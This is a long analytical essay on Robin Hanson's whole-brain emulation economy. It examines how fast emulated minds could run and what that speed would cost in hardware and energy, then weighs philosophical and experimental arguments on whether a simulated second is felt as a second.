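Hanson starts from the fact that the brain is highly parallel. Billions of slow neurons work at once, so many processors can share the simulation. Suppose 1,000 processors run an em at normal speed, each simulating a thousandth of the brain. An employer who wants double the speed can rent 2,000 processors and give each one half as many neurons. Each simulated second then takes half as long on twice as many machines, so it costs the same as before, but an hour of real time costs twice as much. In terms of H / C, H doubles and C stays the same.

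Hanson thinks cost is probably proportional to speed from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. In the book's *Scales* chapter, he calls the upper end of this range the "top cheap" speed. Above it, each 1 per cent increase in speed raises the cost by more than 1 per cent, until no further increase is possible at any price.

The cost of memory, which is about the same at any speed, sets the lower end of the speed range. If memory costs m per wall-clock hour and computing at human speed costs k, an em running at s times human speed costs m + ks per hour, and slowing it down further saves little once s is near m/k. Using numbers that AI Impacts collected on the brain's memory and computing capacity, Hanson estimated that the slowest ems would run at 10^-14 to 10^-6 of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10^-10. At the middle speed, an em running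 since the beginning of the universe would have lived through about a year. At the fastest speed in his range, it would have lived through about 14,000 years, although AI Impacts gives a thousand. Since k is proportional to C, a C that is 1,000 times too low makes the estimated speed of the slowest ems 1,000 times too high.

### Where the million comes from

Hanson estimates the top cheap speed in two ways. The first compares signal speeds. Human nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second, which is between about one million and 300 million times faster. BioNumbers' *Axon diameter and conduction velocity* lists a similar range for monkey nerve fibres, 0.3 to 120 metres per second.

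The lower ratio sets the limit for a whole brain. Electronic signals have the smallest speed advantage over the fastest fibres, so a brain-sized emulation could run at most at about 1.25 million times human speed, even though its slower connections could run much faster.

Hanson states that this ratio applies to em brains the size of human ones, and that smaller em brains could be proportionally faster. Larger ones would be proportionally slower. A human brain is about 15 centimetres across, so if the emulation's processors were spread over 100 metres, as in a large computer hall, the maximum would be about 1,900. The message delays measured on LineShine lower the maximum further.

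The second estimate is based on the time needed to compute when a neuron fires. Hanson writes that real neurons usually seem to need at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits can switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, over ten billion times faster. If a parallel program could compute a neuron's firing in 10,000 of these circuit cycles, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson thinks this is feasible because quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles. He adds that the top cheap speed could be lower if energy and cooling are too expensive to make the fastest circuits worth using.

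Timings of real brain simulations suggest that both of Hanson's inputs are optimistic. No processor has a clock as fast as the fastest circuits he considers. At the clock rate of the record-holding Graphcore cores, his 10,000 cycles per neuron reaction would give a speedup of about 3,700. The Graphcore program also takes about 8,000 cycles to simulate 0.1 milliseconds, whereas Hanson allows 10,000 cycles for 20 milliseconds. On his fastest circuits, that program would reach a speedup of about 8,000. Specialised hardware with a processor for every neuron might need far fewer cycles and exceed that speedup, but nobody has written the program that a speedup of a million depends on.

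### Why the typical em is a kilo-em

In *Variations*, another chapter of the book, Hanson expects the first ems to run at roughly human speed. Most ems would soon move to a common speed of about 1,000 times human speed (between 250 and 4,000). This is far below his top cheap speed, so hardware cost doesn't explain it.

One reason to run ems fast is to keep their skills from going out of date. Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks and jobs to change as it grows. Workers slower than kilo-ems would see their jobs change mid-career. A kilo-em lives through about 80 years in a month, so its early training stays useful for most of its working life.

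Ems have a reason not to run even faster, because they can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if signals travel between them in less time than they take to react. For kilo-ems, Hanson puts the maximum distance at 15 kilometres. Light covers that distance and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second. An em ten times faster could talk naturally only with ems within 1.5 kilometres, and would lose easy contact with much of a large city. Hanson therefore expects typical speeds to fall slowly later in the em era, as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

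The next table applies his rules to other speeds. He gives the talking distance and body size for kilo-ems, and the other rows scale them in proportion.

| Speed relative to a human | Distance for natural conversation | Wall-clock time for an 80-year life | Height of a matching body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 80 years | 1.6 m |
| 100 | 150 km | about 10 months | 1.6 cm |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 29 days | 1.6 mm |
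| 1,000,000 | 15 m | 42 minutes | 0.0016 mm |

Under the career argument, the typical speed depends on the growth forecast, so if Hanson is wrong about the doubling time, he is probably wrong about the speed too. If the economy doubled every 15 years, roughly as the world economy does now, an em would need to run only about five times faster than a human to fit an 80-year life into one doubling.

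A faster em suits a smaller body, because short limbs swing faster than long ones and a brain's reaction times need to match the limbs it controls. A kilo-em would find a physical body about a millimetre tall natural to control. Gravity would seem weaker to it, because in one subjective second, a thousandth of a real second, a dropped object falls about 0.005 millimetres, or 0.3 per cent of the em's height. For a human, an object falls about three body heights in one second.

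Hanson also expects some ems to be much faster than others. A fast manager can supervise more people, and one fast programmer can write a large piece of software that would otherwise need a team. Leaders gain privately from out-thinking the people they negotiate with. But ems who often talk to each other benefit from running at similar speeds, so he expects speeds to cluster. Each cluster would be about eight times faster than the one below. Faster ems would have higher status, and the clusters would form a class system. An employee could still talk to a much faster boss by moving to faster hardware for the meeting.

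### Speed estimates that leave out the operation count

Other authors arrive at speedups of ten thousand or a million by comparing the speeds of components, or by assuming the speedup outright. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, describes a "speed superintelligence", a mind like a human's but much faster. His simplest example is a brain emulation on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The last figure is about right, since eight hours times a million is about 900 years. Bostrom also says the emulation would watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours, but at 10,000 times human speed a fall of 1.5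 metres would last about an hour and a half.

These speeds are premises of the example. The passage gives no operation count for the brain and no computer to run it on.

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, applies a millionfold speedup to an AI that learns to design proteins and orders them by courier. The delivery takes a week, which he counts as 19,500 years of subjective time. (The exact figure is about 19,200 years. He seems to round a subjective year to 31 real seconds.) He also argues that simulating a particular person's brain takes far more useful computing power than the brain itself has, because the program has to reproduce every accident of biology that affects how the brain processes information. So he doesn't claim that a computer as powerful as a brain could run an emulation, let alone run one a million times faster.

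*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, defends a smaller ratio. Transistors switch billions of times per second, while unusually fast neurons fire about 100 times. Even if a computer needed 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike, the page argues, an AI could think 10,000 times faster than a human. The comparison is meant to show what is physically possible, not to predict how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take.

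The difference between this kind of estimate and H / C is the difference between steps that must happen in sequence and the total number of operations. Let D be the number of steps the program has to do one after another for each simulated second, and let f be the number of steps per second that the circuits can do. Then an emulation must satisfy both

speedup ≤ f / D and speedup ≤ H / C.

With a billion steps per second and 1,000 steps for each of 100 spikes, f / D is 10^9 / 10^5, or 10,000. This result doesn't depend on the number of synapses or of circuits working in parallel, so it is the same for a worm and a human. f / D is the highest speed the circuits allow, while H / C is the speed a particular computer can deliver, and so determines what that speed costs.

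Even the highest speed is lower than clock rates suggest. The post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that an A100 graphics chip has a clock cycle of about a nanosecond but needs about 4.5 microseconds to multiply even the smallest matrices. To get close to its rated FLOP/s, it has to work on matrices so large that each multiplication takes about 100 microseconds. The post recommends comparing minds and machines by how much arithmetic they do.

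A hardware engineer replied in the comments that a neural network could run about a million times faster than the brain if every connection had its own multiplying circuit. He calculated that a network with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100 chip and would run one to two million times faster than the brain, whose "clock" he took to be about 1,000 cycles per second. A human brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so the same design would need the silicon of at least about 180 million H100s. The author objected that light would take too long to cross such a large machine for one clock to govern all of it. The engineer answered that large chips already use many separate clocks and allow extra cycles for distant signals. That would remove the need for a single clock, but signals would still take time to arrive.

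### What more speed costs in energy

The assumption that cost is proportional to speed relies on running a faster em on more processors. Running the same processors faster costs more per operation, because on conventional chips a faster clock needs a higher voltage, and the energy for each switch rises with the square of the voltage. This affects Hanson's argument only once the brain model is divided so finely that adding processors no longer speeds it up.

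Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, works out the costs for hardware from about 2035, when he predicts the energy per operation will have fallen to the thermodynamic minimum for erasing a bit. Only reversible computing, which rarely erases bits, can use less. Its gates have to run slowly enough for voltages and currents to change smoothly, and halving a gate's speed halves the number of bits it erases per operation.

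Let n be the number of processors and s their speed. Let p be the rent for one processor, and let q set the cost of energy and cooling. Then

total cost = pn + qns²

operations done = ns

cost per operation = p/s + qs

The cost per operation is lowest when p = qs², where the rent equals the bill for energy and cooling. Hanson concludes that owners of reversible hardware will spend half their budget on each. He also expects cooling pipes to take up about half the volume of em cities.

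The energy term reflects a physical limit as well as an engineering one. *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (Earley, 2022) proves that a computer in thermal contact with its surroundings must dissipate entropy, and derives a lower bound on the entropy per operation that is proportional to the rate of computation.

On reversible hardware, an em's cost stays proportional to its speed as long as its owner can speed it up by adding processors that run at their cheapest speed. Above the top cheap speed, the em can go faster only if each processor runs faster. Running the processors at x times their cheapest speed makes each operation (x + 1/x)/2 times as expensive. Doubling their speed therefore adds 25 per cent to the cost of each simulated hour, and running them ten times as fast makes it about five times as expensive. Hanson also uses adjustable processor speed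 to let ems vary their speed temporarily without moving to other hardware.

Slowing gates to their cheapest speed lengthens signal delays. At a tenth of the speed, the em's brain needs ten times as many gates to do the same work, which makes it about 2.2 times as wide and lowers the speed limit set by signal delays by the same factor. Hanson's figure of a million times human speed assumes a brain-sized machine, but reversible hardware saves energy by being large and slow.

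Reversible computing also needs extra operations. *Reversible Agents* (Hanson 1992) points out that a computer can do a task with a clear beginning and end while producing almost no entropy, but that a robot that keeps observing, acting and talking doesn't fit this pattern. Hanson's *The Age of Em* proposes that ems who talk to each other coordinate to reverse their messages later. Operations that undo earlier ones don't advance the em's life, so an em on such hardware would need more than C operations per simulated second.

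### One fast mind or a thousand slow ones

Suppose that one em at 1,000 times human speed costs exactly as much as 1,000 ems at human speed. Which would an employer choose?

For a single task, speeding up one worker usually helps more than adding workers. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. A fast worker can also do everything a team does at once, one step after another. The discussion includes the objection that a team has more varied knowledge, and the response that one fast system could try different approaches at different times.

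That reply is less convincing for emulated people, because an em has the habits and training of one person. Hanson notes that slow ems can each specialize in fewer tasks and do them better, while a fast em can coordinate more tasks. He also expects minds to become inflexible with experience, so that after a few subjective centuries an em can no longer compete with younger ones. A kilo-em would live through 300 subjective years in about four months, and a mega-em in less than three hours. A long project would need a series of mega-ems, each of whom would have to learn what the previous one knew.

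Communication also makes many slow minds cheaper to run than a few fast ones. Suppose engineers divide a simulated brain into cubes, each on its own processor. With 1,000 times as many processors, each cube has a thousandth of the volume but a hundredth of the surface. The traffic through its surface is then ten times as large relative to its arithmetic, even before counting the long fibres that connect distant regions. On LineShine, the half-brain model lost efficiency at the largest scale, which made each simulated second cost about a third more. An employer who buys 1,000 slow ems avoids that cost because separate ems don't have to exchange spikes with each other.

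Even if cost stayed proportional to speed up to a million times human speed, it might not be best to run only a handful of people, each using a whole data centre. Hanson's main reason is that fast ems have to be close to the people they work with. Speed therefore also costs rent in the crowded city centre, and beyond some point the em has few people left to talk to. He also lists "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures of his economy. A negotiator gains by being faster than the other side, but if both sides pay for more speed, neither gains an advantage over the other.

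Some work can't go any faster because the physical world is slow. Yudkowsky's AI has to wait a week for a courier however fast it thinks. He answers that it would use the time to find better options and then build tools that work at its own speed. Hanson accepts that some innovation depends on the pace of physical processes, but expects firms to compensate by spending more on other inputs, so research in many of these fields would slow only modestly.

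Hanson has also answered a more extreme argument for fast minds, in which a million outstanding researchers, each running a million times faster than a human, finish three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. He replies that these mega-ems would each cost at least a million times as much as a human-speed em. The project would therefore take the resources of a trillion human-speed ems, and the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for it. If each simulated second takes 10^18 operations, then by H / C the project needs 10^30 FLOP/s, about 450 billion times the peak speed of the LineShine nodes that ran the largest brain simulation.

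Hanson also cites evidence that research progress grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, but his case depends mainly on the price. The square root wouldn't be enough on its own, because if speed counted in the same way as the number of researchers, the three centuries would still shrink to about eight hours.

### Speed or cheap copies

Much of *The Age of Em*, including its argument about wages, doesn't depend on how fast ems run. Hanson expects that once companies have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and supporting utilities. Employers can copy a good worker as often as they like, so no worker can demand much more than that. Speed doesn't change this because a kilo-em does 1,000 times as much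 work per day as a human-speed em and uses 1,000 times as much hardware.

But wages depend directly on C. A machine of about 10^18 FLOP/s, which Zanichelli and colleagues price at $600 million, costs roughly $13,700 per hour over five years, before electricity. At C = 10^15, an hour of an em's time would cost about $14, so ems could already compete with human workers in many jobs. At 10^18 it would cost $13,700, and at 10^22 about $137 million. These figures assume the program uses the machine's full speed. If it used 1 per cent, the hour would cost 100 times as much. Hanson describes an economy with much cheaper computers, but his argument for low wages applies only once an em costs less than a human.

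Hanson's estimate that the em economy would double every few weeks doesn't depend on em speed either. He bases it on how long today's factories would take to produce their own mass in new equipment, and on how much faster the economy grew after each earlier transition, such as the rise of farming and industry. The em economy would grow quickly mainly because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. He includes the idea that faster minds would greatly speed up growth in his list of "growth myths".

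| Hanson's conclusion | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Wages fall close to the cost of hardware | cheap copies and competition |
| The economy doubles every few weeks | factories that make workers as fast as other capital |
| Employers train one worker and copy it many times, or make copies for a single task | cheap copies |
| Managers run faster than their staff, and retirees live very slowly at little cost | cost proportional to speed, whatever the typical speed |
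| A career fits into one doubling, and most ems can meet others across a city 15 kilometres wide | a typical speed near 1,000 |
| A natural body is a millimetre tall, and physical travel seems very slow | a typical speed near 1,000 |

Suppose that communication delays limited ems to 100 times human speed. Copies could still be cheap and wages low, and if the factories worked as Hanson expects, the economy would still double every few weeks. An 80-year life would then take almost ten months. If the economy doubled every three weeks, it would double about 14 times during that life and grow roughly 16,000-fold. Workers' trades would disappear repeatedly, and Hanson's picture of ems who train once and spend a career in a stable job would no longer hold.

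## Whether a simulated second is felt as a second

In Hanson's economy, a worker who runs at 1,000 times human speed lives about 80 years in a month. Operation counts and timings show only how quickly a computer could take a brain model through 80 years of simulated activity. Somebody still has to argue that the emulated person would feel each simulated second as a second. Sandberg and Bostrom set theories of mind aside in their roadmap, so the argument comes mainly from philosophers. It has three premises:

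- Same states: the emulation passes through states that correspond to the brain's, in the same order and with the same causes.
- Organisation: what a system experiences depends only on this pattern of causes, whatever material the system consists of.
- Speed: running the whole pattern faster or slower leaves the pattern unchanged.

If all three are true, the emulation has the experiences the brain would have had, and an hour of them feels like an hour even if the computer computes it in four seconds.

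### The same states in the same order

Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful if it behaves as the original does, "possibly with a speed difference". Their strict definition explains why they can allow one. A system has a state x, which changes by a rule f that also depends on the inputs I:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

Another system emulates it if that system's states, once relabelled, follow the same rule. Because t only counts steps, a computer that takes a microsecond per step and one that takes a year per step can both meet the definition.

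Probably no computer could emulate a brain in this strict sense. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny error in the starting state grows until the model and the original do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that real brains contain a good deal of noise and still have meaningful states. They settle for a model that stays within the range of what the brain might have done under the same noise. That is probably enough for questions about duration, because slightly different neural firing might change what you think during a morning, but presumably not how long the morning feels.

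Parallel computers raise another difficulty for the argument, because parts of the emulated brain can be at different simulated times. A program that uses signal delays can let one node run 20 steps ahead of another, so at a given physical moment the emulation's visual cortex may be two simulated milliseconds ahead of its auditory cortex. The computer may never hold the state of the whole brain at a single simulated moment. Defenders of the argument can answer that every neuron still receives every spike at the right simulated time, so causes and effects keep their order. That answer fails only if experience requires the parts of a brain to be active at the same physical time.

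The rule also applies to the inputs. An emulation goes through the brain's states only if sights, sounds and bodily sensations arrive at the simulated moments when the brain would have received them. At 1,000 times human speed, an ordinary camera that takes 60 pictures per second would deliver one every 17 simulated seconds, and a robot arm that takes half a second to reach for a cup would seem to take more than eight minutes. The 440 Hz note that orchestras tune to would vibrate less than once every two simulated seconds, far too slowly for the emulated person to hear.

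A fast mind's virtual body has to supply the heartbeat and breathing that a brain normally senses, and supply them at the mind's own speed. Its virtual surroundings also have to respond quickly. If a mind ran a thousand times faster than real time and the virtual world took a real millisecond to register a hand movement, the emulated person would wait a full second of simulated time to see the hand move.

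### Whether organisation is enough for experience

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) defends the premise about organisation. A system's organisation consists of its components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the others and on outside inputs. Chalmers argues that if a system shares a conscious system's organisation in enough detail to determine its behaviour, it has exactly the same experiences. He thinks the pattern among neurons is probably detailed enough.

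He starts by supposing the opposite, that a robot whose silicon chips have the same organisation as your neurons could feel nothing. Surgeons could replace your neurons with chips one at a time, each responding to signals exactly as the old neuron did, until you had the robot's brain. You would behave the same way throughout, yet your experience would have to disappear somewhere along the way. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would end all your experience, and no known fundamental law of physics produces such a jump.

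If experience faded gradually instead, there would be someone halfway between the human and the robot, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing only a tepid pink. He reasons as well as anyone but is wrong about almost everything he feels. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes experience wouldn't fade and the robot would be conscious.

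This argument shows only that a copy would have some experience. To show that it would have the same experience, Chalmers supposes that you see red where your silicon copy sees blue. Somewhere in the series between you and the copy, two systems must differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. A surgeon could install the silicon version of that tenth in your head as a backup, with a switch. Each flip of the switch would change the apple in front of you from red to blue or back. But the two circuits do the same job, so you would notice nothing and say nothing, even while paying full attention.

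Both arguments rely on the assumption that a rational, attentive person can't be badly wrong about their own experience. The philosopher John Searle rejected one way of applying it, imagining that a patient might lose their experiences, know it, and hear their own voice say "I see a red object" without being able to stop it. Chalmers replies that the patient's remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, so nothing in the brain could constitute the new belief or the patient's horror. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, rejects the assumption itself. He doesn't find it absurd that introspection would miss a real difference in such a case, and concludes that the argument about the switch fails.

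Some real people are badly wrong about their own experience, such as blind patients who insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that illness has damaged the way these patients form beliefs, while Joe's reasoning works perfectly. Chalmers also accepts that his thought experiments make the principle plausible without proving it.

Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can be conscious, because the laws of nature might prevent other materials from having the necessary organisation. Chalmers would agree, since he says his principle doesn't apply to silicon if silicon can't do a neuron's job. This is a serious condition for emulation, because the principle helps only if the computer model reproduces the brain's organisation in enough detail, which is the premise of sufficient level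 again.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, leads to a more direct objection. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its physical parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Consciousness therefore depends on the hardware, not the program. In an ordinary digital computer, each transistor directly affects only a few others, and the same circuits can run a spreadsheet or a brain model. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch conclude that such a computer would have practically no consciousness even if it ran a perfect simulation of a human brain. If they are right, running the simulation 1,000 times faster would still produce practically no experience.

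Chalmers's paper contains a possible reply. He imagines tiny people who each do the work of one neuron. They gradually take over one another's tasks, writing down each neuron's state, until one person does everything. An ordinary processor does something similar with a brain model in memory. If experience faded during the merger, the result would again be someone who, like Joe, was wrong about what he felt.

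A supporter of integrated information theory can accept this, because the theory already separates consciousness from the processing that produces people's judgements. The disagreement is therefore over whether the two can separate in a healthy mind, and nobody has devised an experiment that would settle it. The theory does allow that machines of other designs could be conscious. An analogue chip such as BrainScaleS-2 would presumably be a better candidate than the digital processors that hold the speed records.

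### Whether speed makes a difference

Chalmers mentions speed as one of a few loopholes in his argument. A circuit that runs 1,000 times too fast won't work when connected to a normal brain, so the switch test doesn't apply directly. But you could slow the circuit down and then do the test, which leaves open at most the possibility that the change of speed itself alters the experience. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed could turn red into blue when nothing else could.

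Chalmers's answer works better for colour than for duration, because speed has no obvious connection with what red looks like but does have one with how long things seem to last. Someone could accept everything he says about colours, sounds and pains and still think that a simulated hour feels like 3.6 seconds to a mind that gets through it in 3.6 seconds.

The case of Joe suggests a reply. Suppose an operator speeds up an emulation and its surroundings by 1 per cent at a time, reaching 1,000 times human speed after about 700 increases. At every speed, the emulated person reads the same chapters in a simulated hour, gets hungry at the same page and says that about an hour has passed. If the hour felt like a few seconds at the highest speed, this person would be as wrong about their experience as Joe is. This will not persuade anyone who thinks introspection can fail badly. Healthy people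 often misjudge durations, but their errors are small, whereas this one would be a factor of 1,000 and no amount of attention could reveal it.

The premise that speed makes no difference to experience also has odd consequences when an emulation runs slowly. Suppose a clerk runs it with pencil and paper, doing one operation per second. If a simulated second takes 10^18 operations, the clerk needs about 32 billion years to complete it, more than twice the age of the universe. The premise implies that the marks on the paper produce a person for whom that second feels like any other. Many people find this incredible, as they do the suggestion that the population of China could produce a group mind by passing messages as neurons do. Chalmers replies that it seems just as incredible that 10^11 neurons produce a mind, yet they do.

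Mogensen considers a different argument for the same premise. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a sequence of configurations, and the model doesn't specify how long the machine spends in each one. If the mind is a computation of this sort, how long each configuration lasts should make no difference to it.

Mogensen rejects the argument because cognitive scientists already see the lack of time in such models as a defect. To describe real thinking, they have to add assumptions about how long the brain takes for each operation. Conscious experience also unfolds in time, so he presumes that a model without time is incomplete. His objection removes one reason to think that speed makes no difference to experience, but it doesn't show that speed does make a difference.

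### Simulated seconds, neural events and operations

An estimate that converts FLOP/s into years of life can seem to support three claims about experienced time, which give different answers in a few cases. Experienced time might depend on simulated seconds, so that a person's life lasts as long as the model's clock shows. It might depend on neural events, so that a second with twice as many spikes lasts twice as long for the person. Or it might depend on hardware operations, so that a computer that does twice as much arithmetic produces twice as much experience.

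| Case | Simulated time | Neural events | Hardware operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step cut from 0.1 to 0.05 milliseconds | unchanged | almost unchanged | up to about twice as many |
| One second at 15 spikes per neuron instead of 7 | unchanged | 2.1 times as many | about 1.5 to 2.1 times as many |
| One minute of a seizure with loss of awareness | one minute | very many | as many as usual, or more |
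| One hour of dreamless sleep | one hour | many | many |
| Program paused for an hour | none | none | none |

Halving the time step nearly doubled the number of operations for the earlier example neuron but only made the calculation more accurate. If experienced time were proportional to the number of operations, a programmer could nearly double how long an emulated person's life felt by halving the step, without giving that person any more thoughts or memories.

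Lu and colleagues timed the Digital Brain at several firing rates, including 7 and 15 spikes per second. With the example neuron's operation counts, a time-driven program needs about one and a half times as many operations at the higher of these two rates, while an event-driven program needs 2.1 times as many. If experience followed neural events, a second at the higher rate would last 2.1 times as long for the person, whatever those spikes were doing.

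Some psychologists connect felt duration with the amount of processing in the brain. In the "oddball" illusion, one different item in a series of otherwise identical images or sounds seems to last longer than the others, although it doesn't. One explanation is that it attracts more attention. Another is that the brain processes repeated items with less effort, so they seem shorter. In the draft paper *Subjective Duration* (2013), the philosopher Lee accepts that the rate of processing may influence how long something seems, but denies that felt duration consists in it.

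Lee compares information processing to a clock. A brain could estimate time from how much information it has processed, just as you could estimate time by watching a candle burn down. But a creature could process plenty of information without any mechanism for tracking time, and another could track time with dedicated circuits that ignore the flow of information. Closing your eyes removes much of the information reaching consciousness, yet time doesn't seem to speed up. These examples count against the claim about neural events, since the number of spikes is an even cruder measure than the flow of information.

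Seizures and dreamless sleep are a problem for all three claims. In a generalised seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire together and the person loses awareness. In deep sleep, cortical neurons continue to fire, in slow waves of activity and silence, while the sleeper may experience nothing. An emulation of either state would use simulated time, spikes and operations while producing little or no experience. The claim that a simulated second feels like a second should therefore be limited to seconds when the brain would have been conscious. An 80-year life contains more than 25 years of sleep, and people dream for only part of that.

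Pausing an emulation separates all of these measures from wall-clock time. If an operator saves an emulation mid-sentence and restarts it an hour later, it finishes the sentence as if nothing had happened. It went through no new states during that hour, so on any of the three claims the hour adds nothing to the person's life.

Of the three measures, H / C gives only simulated seconds. To get neural events, you would multiply H / C by the number of events in a simulated second, which depends on how often the neurons fire. To get operations, you would use H alone, so how much computation the brain model needs would not matter.

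Estimates of experienced time can differ greatly depending on whether experience follows simulated time or the number of operations. On a machine running at 10^21 FLOP/s, a spiking emulation with event-driven synapses, which needs 10^16 FLOP per simulated second, would simulate about 11 years of a person's life in an hour. An emulation that updates every synapse at every time step needs 10^19 and would simulate about four days. Both do the same number of operations in that hour, so if experience followed operations, the two people would experience the same amount of time.

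Serial depth, the number of steps that must run one after another to produce a simulated second, limits how fast the emulation can run but doesn't change how many simulated seconds it has lived through. A more efficient algorithm that calculates the same neural states raises H / C, so the person gets through more simulated time per hour of computing.

### What experiments have measured

Nobody can speed up a whole human brain, so the evidence on felt duration comes from smaller changes. Mogensen separates felt duration, the conscious experience of time passing at a certain rate, from judged duration, a belief about how much time has passed. Almost all published experiments on time perception are about judged duration. The two seem to be distinct, because for sounds lasting up to half a minute, people's reports of how quickly time was passing were unrelated to their estimates of how long the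 sounds lasted.

People in car accidents often say that time slowed down. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, tested whether frightened people see the world in slow motion. They dropped volunteers backwards from an amusement park tower into a net, a fall of 31 metres that took about 2.5 seconds. Each volunteer wore a wrist display that alternated rapidly between a number and its negative image. Anyone could read the number at a slow rate, but above a certain rate the two images merged. The experimenters set the display slightly faster than each person could read on the ground, so that the number would become readable if vision speeded up during the fall.

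Seven volunteers also used a stopwatch to show how long the falls had seemed. Their estimates averaged 2.17 seconds for another person's fall and 2.96 seconds for their own, which is 36 per cent longer. If their vision had speeded up by the same amount, they should have read about 79 per cent of the digits. They read far fewer, and did no better than people who took the test on the ground. Stetson and colleagues suggest that fear makes the brain store richer memories, so the fall seems longer afterwards.

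Other research on fear has had mixed results. *The mind's clock in sport*, a review of research on athletes' sense of time, describes a study in which more frightened novice skydivers gave longer estimates of their jumps' duration and more excited ones gave shorter estimates. In a laboratory study, *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect*, fear had no clear effect on people's estimates of how long stimuli lasted.

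The free-fall result is weaker evidence about felt duration than it may seem, because relying on it means assuming that time can feel slower only if vision resolves time more finely. Lee doubts this connection because hearing resolves time much more finely than vision, yet time doesn't pass more slowly in hearing. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips suggest instead that people think faster in an emergency and notice that outside events are slow compared with their thoughts, so time feels slow even though their eyes work no faster. Mogensen calls this explanation cognitivism.

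A rival account, the quantum theory of felt duration, holds that an event feels longer if it takes up more frames of conscious perception. It is based on evidence that conscious perception may consist of separate frames, as a film does. In one experiment, people's visual systems seemed to combine what they saw over windows of about 450 milliseconds.

Both theories are consistent with the claim that a simulated second is felt as a second. An emulated human brain would produce as many frames per simulated second as the biological brain does per second. If its virtual surroundings ran at the same speed as the emulation, its thoughts and the events around it would also have their usual relative speeds, so nothing would feel slow. It would notice a difference in speed only if it watched the physical world, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky's upload does when the coffee mug falls.

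The experiments are therefore compatible with felt equivalence but don't confirm it. They do count against the idea that the brain has a single felt clock. Lee describes research in which an odd sound seemed to last longer, but a flickering light seen at the same time did not appear to flicker more slowly. In a uniformly faster emulation, vision, memory and thought would all speed up together, so the separate mechanisms would keep the same relative timing.

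### Flicker as a measure of felt time

Researchers who compare species sometimes use a different measure, the critical flicker-fusion frequency, which is the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady. It is about 60 flashes per second for humans and 15 for leatherback turtles. It reaches 146 in the pied flycatcher, a small bird, and between 200 and 350 in honeybees, dragonflies and flies. If felt time followed these rates, a flycatcher would live through almost two and a half subjective hours in each hour.

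In Rethink Priorities' *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?*, Jason Schukraft put the chance that flicker-fusion frequency roughly tracks subjective time, even under ideal conditions, at about 40 per cent. Species could have evolved different flicker-fusion frequencies without experiencing time differently. The limited experimental evidence also suggests that the measure doesn't track people's estimates of duration. Differences between people raise further doubt. In a thesis on visual resolution, Haarlem found that flicker-fusion thresholds vary substantially between healthy people but stay stable in each person. If these thresholds measured felt time, some people would always experience days as longer than others do.

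A flicker test would add little for an emulated human. At 1,000 times human speed, someone who could see 60 flashes per simulated second as flicker would see 60,000 per real second as flicker, if the virtual eyes received them. That would confirm that the vision model was running 1,000 times as fast as human vision, which the operator could already read from the program's clock. It couldn't show whether a simulated hour felt as long as an hour does to an ordinary person.

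### Whether experience has an amount

A simulated hour can feel like an hour in two senses. The emulated person may have the same thoughts and sensations as a biological person would have in an hour, and look back on them in the same way. Or the experience itself may contain a definite amount of felt time, an hour's worth. Lee accepts something like the first and rejects the second.

Lee argues that a stretch of experience has no felt length of its own, but recognises that it is natural to think otherwise. In Lee's example, you have to choose between two hour-long sessions of equally intense pain, and your neural processing will run twice as fast in one of them. Most people would choose the session at normal speed because they would expect the other to feel like two hours.

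On Lee's view, the brain gathers information about the recent past and represents it all at once. Hearing one note follow another is a single experience of a short stretch of time, and the stream of consciousness is a series of such experiences. Each can present events as long or short, but the series as a whole has no further felt length, only the impression of its length you form when you look back on it.

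Lee accepts that, on this view, there is no intrinsic difference in feeling between five minutes of constant pain and 15 minutes of pain at the same intensity. Each moment t of the shorter pain can be matched with the moment 3t of the longer one, and the matched moments feel exactly alike. The sufferer may still remember one pain as longer. Lee admits that this conflicts with common sense. Changing people's later impression of a pain doesn't seem to make the pain itself any better, and the impression may change with time or never form at all.

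On Lee's view, a fast and a slow emulation of the same hour would match moment by moment, and afterwards both people would remember it as seeming like an hour. But there would be no intrinsic quantity of experience for H / C to measure, and anyone who added up pleasure or pain by felt hours would need another justification for doing so.

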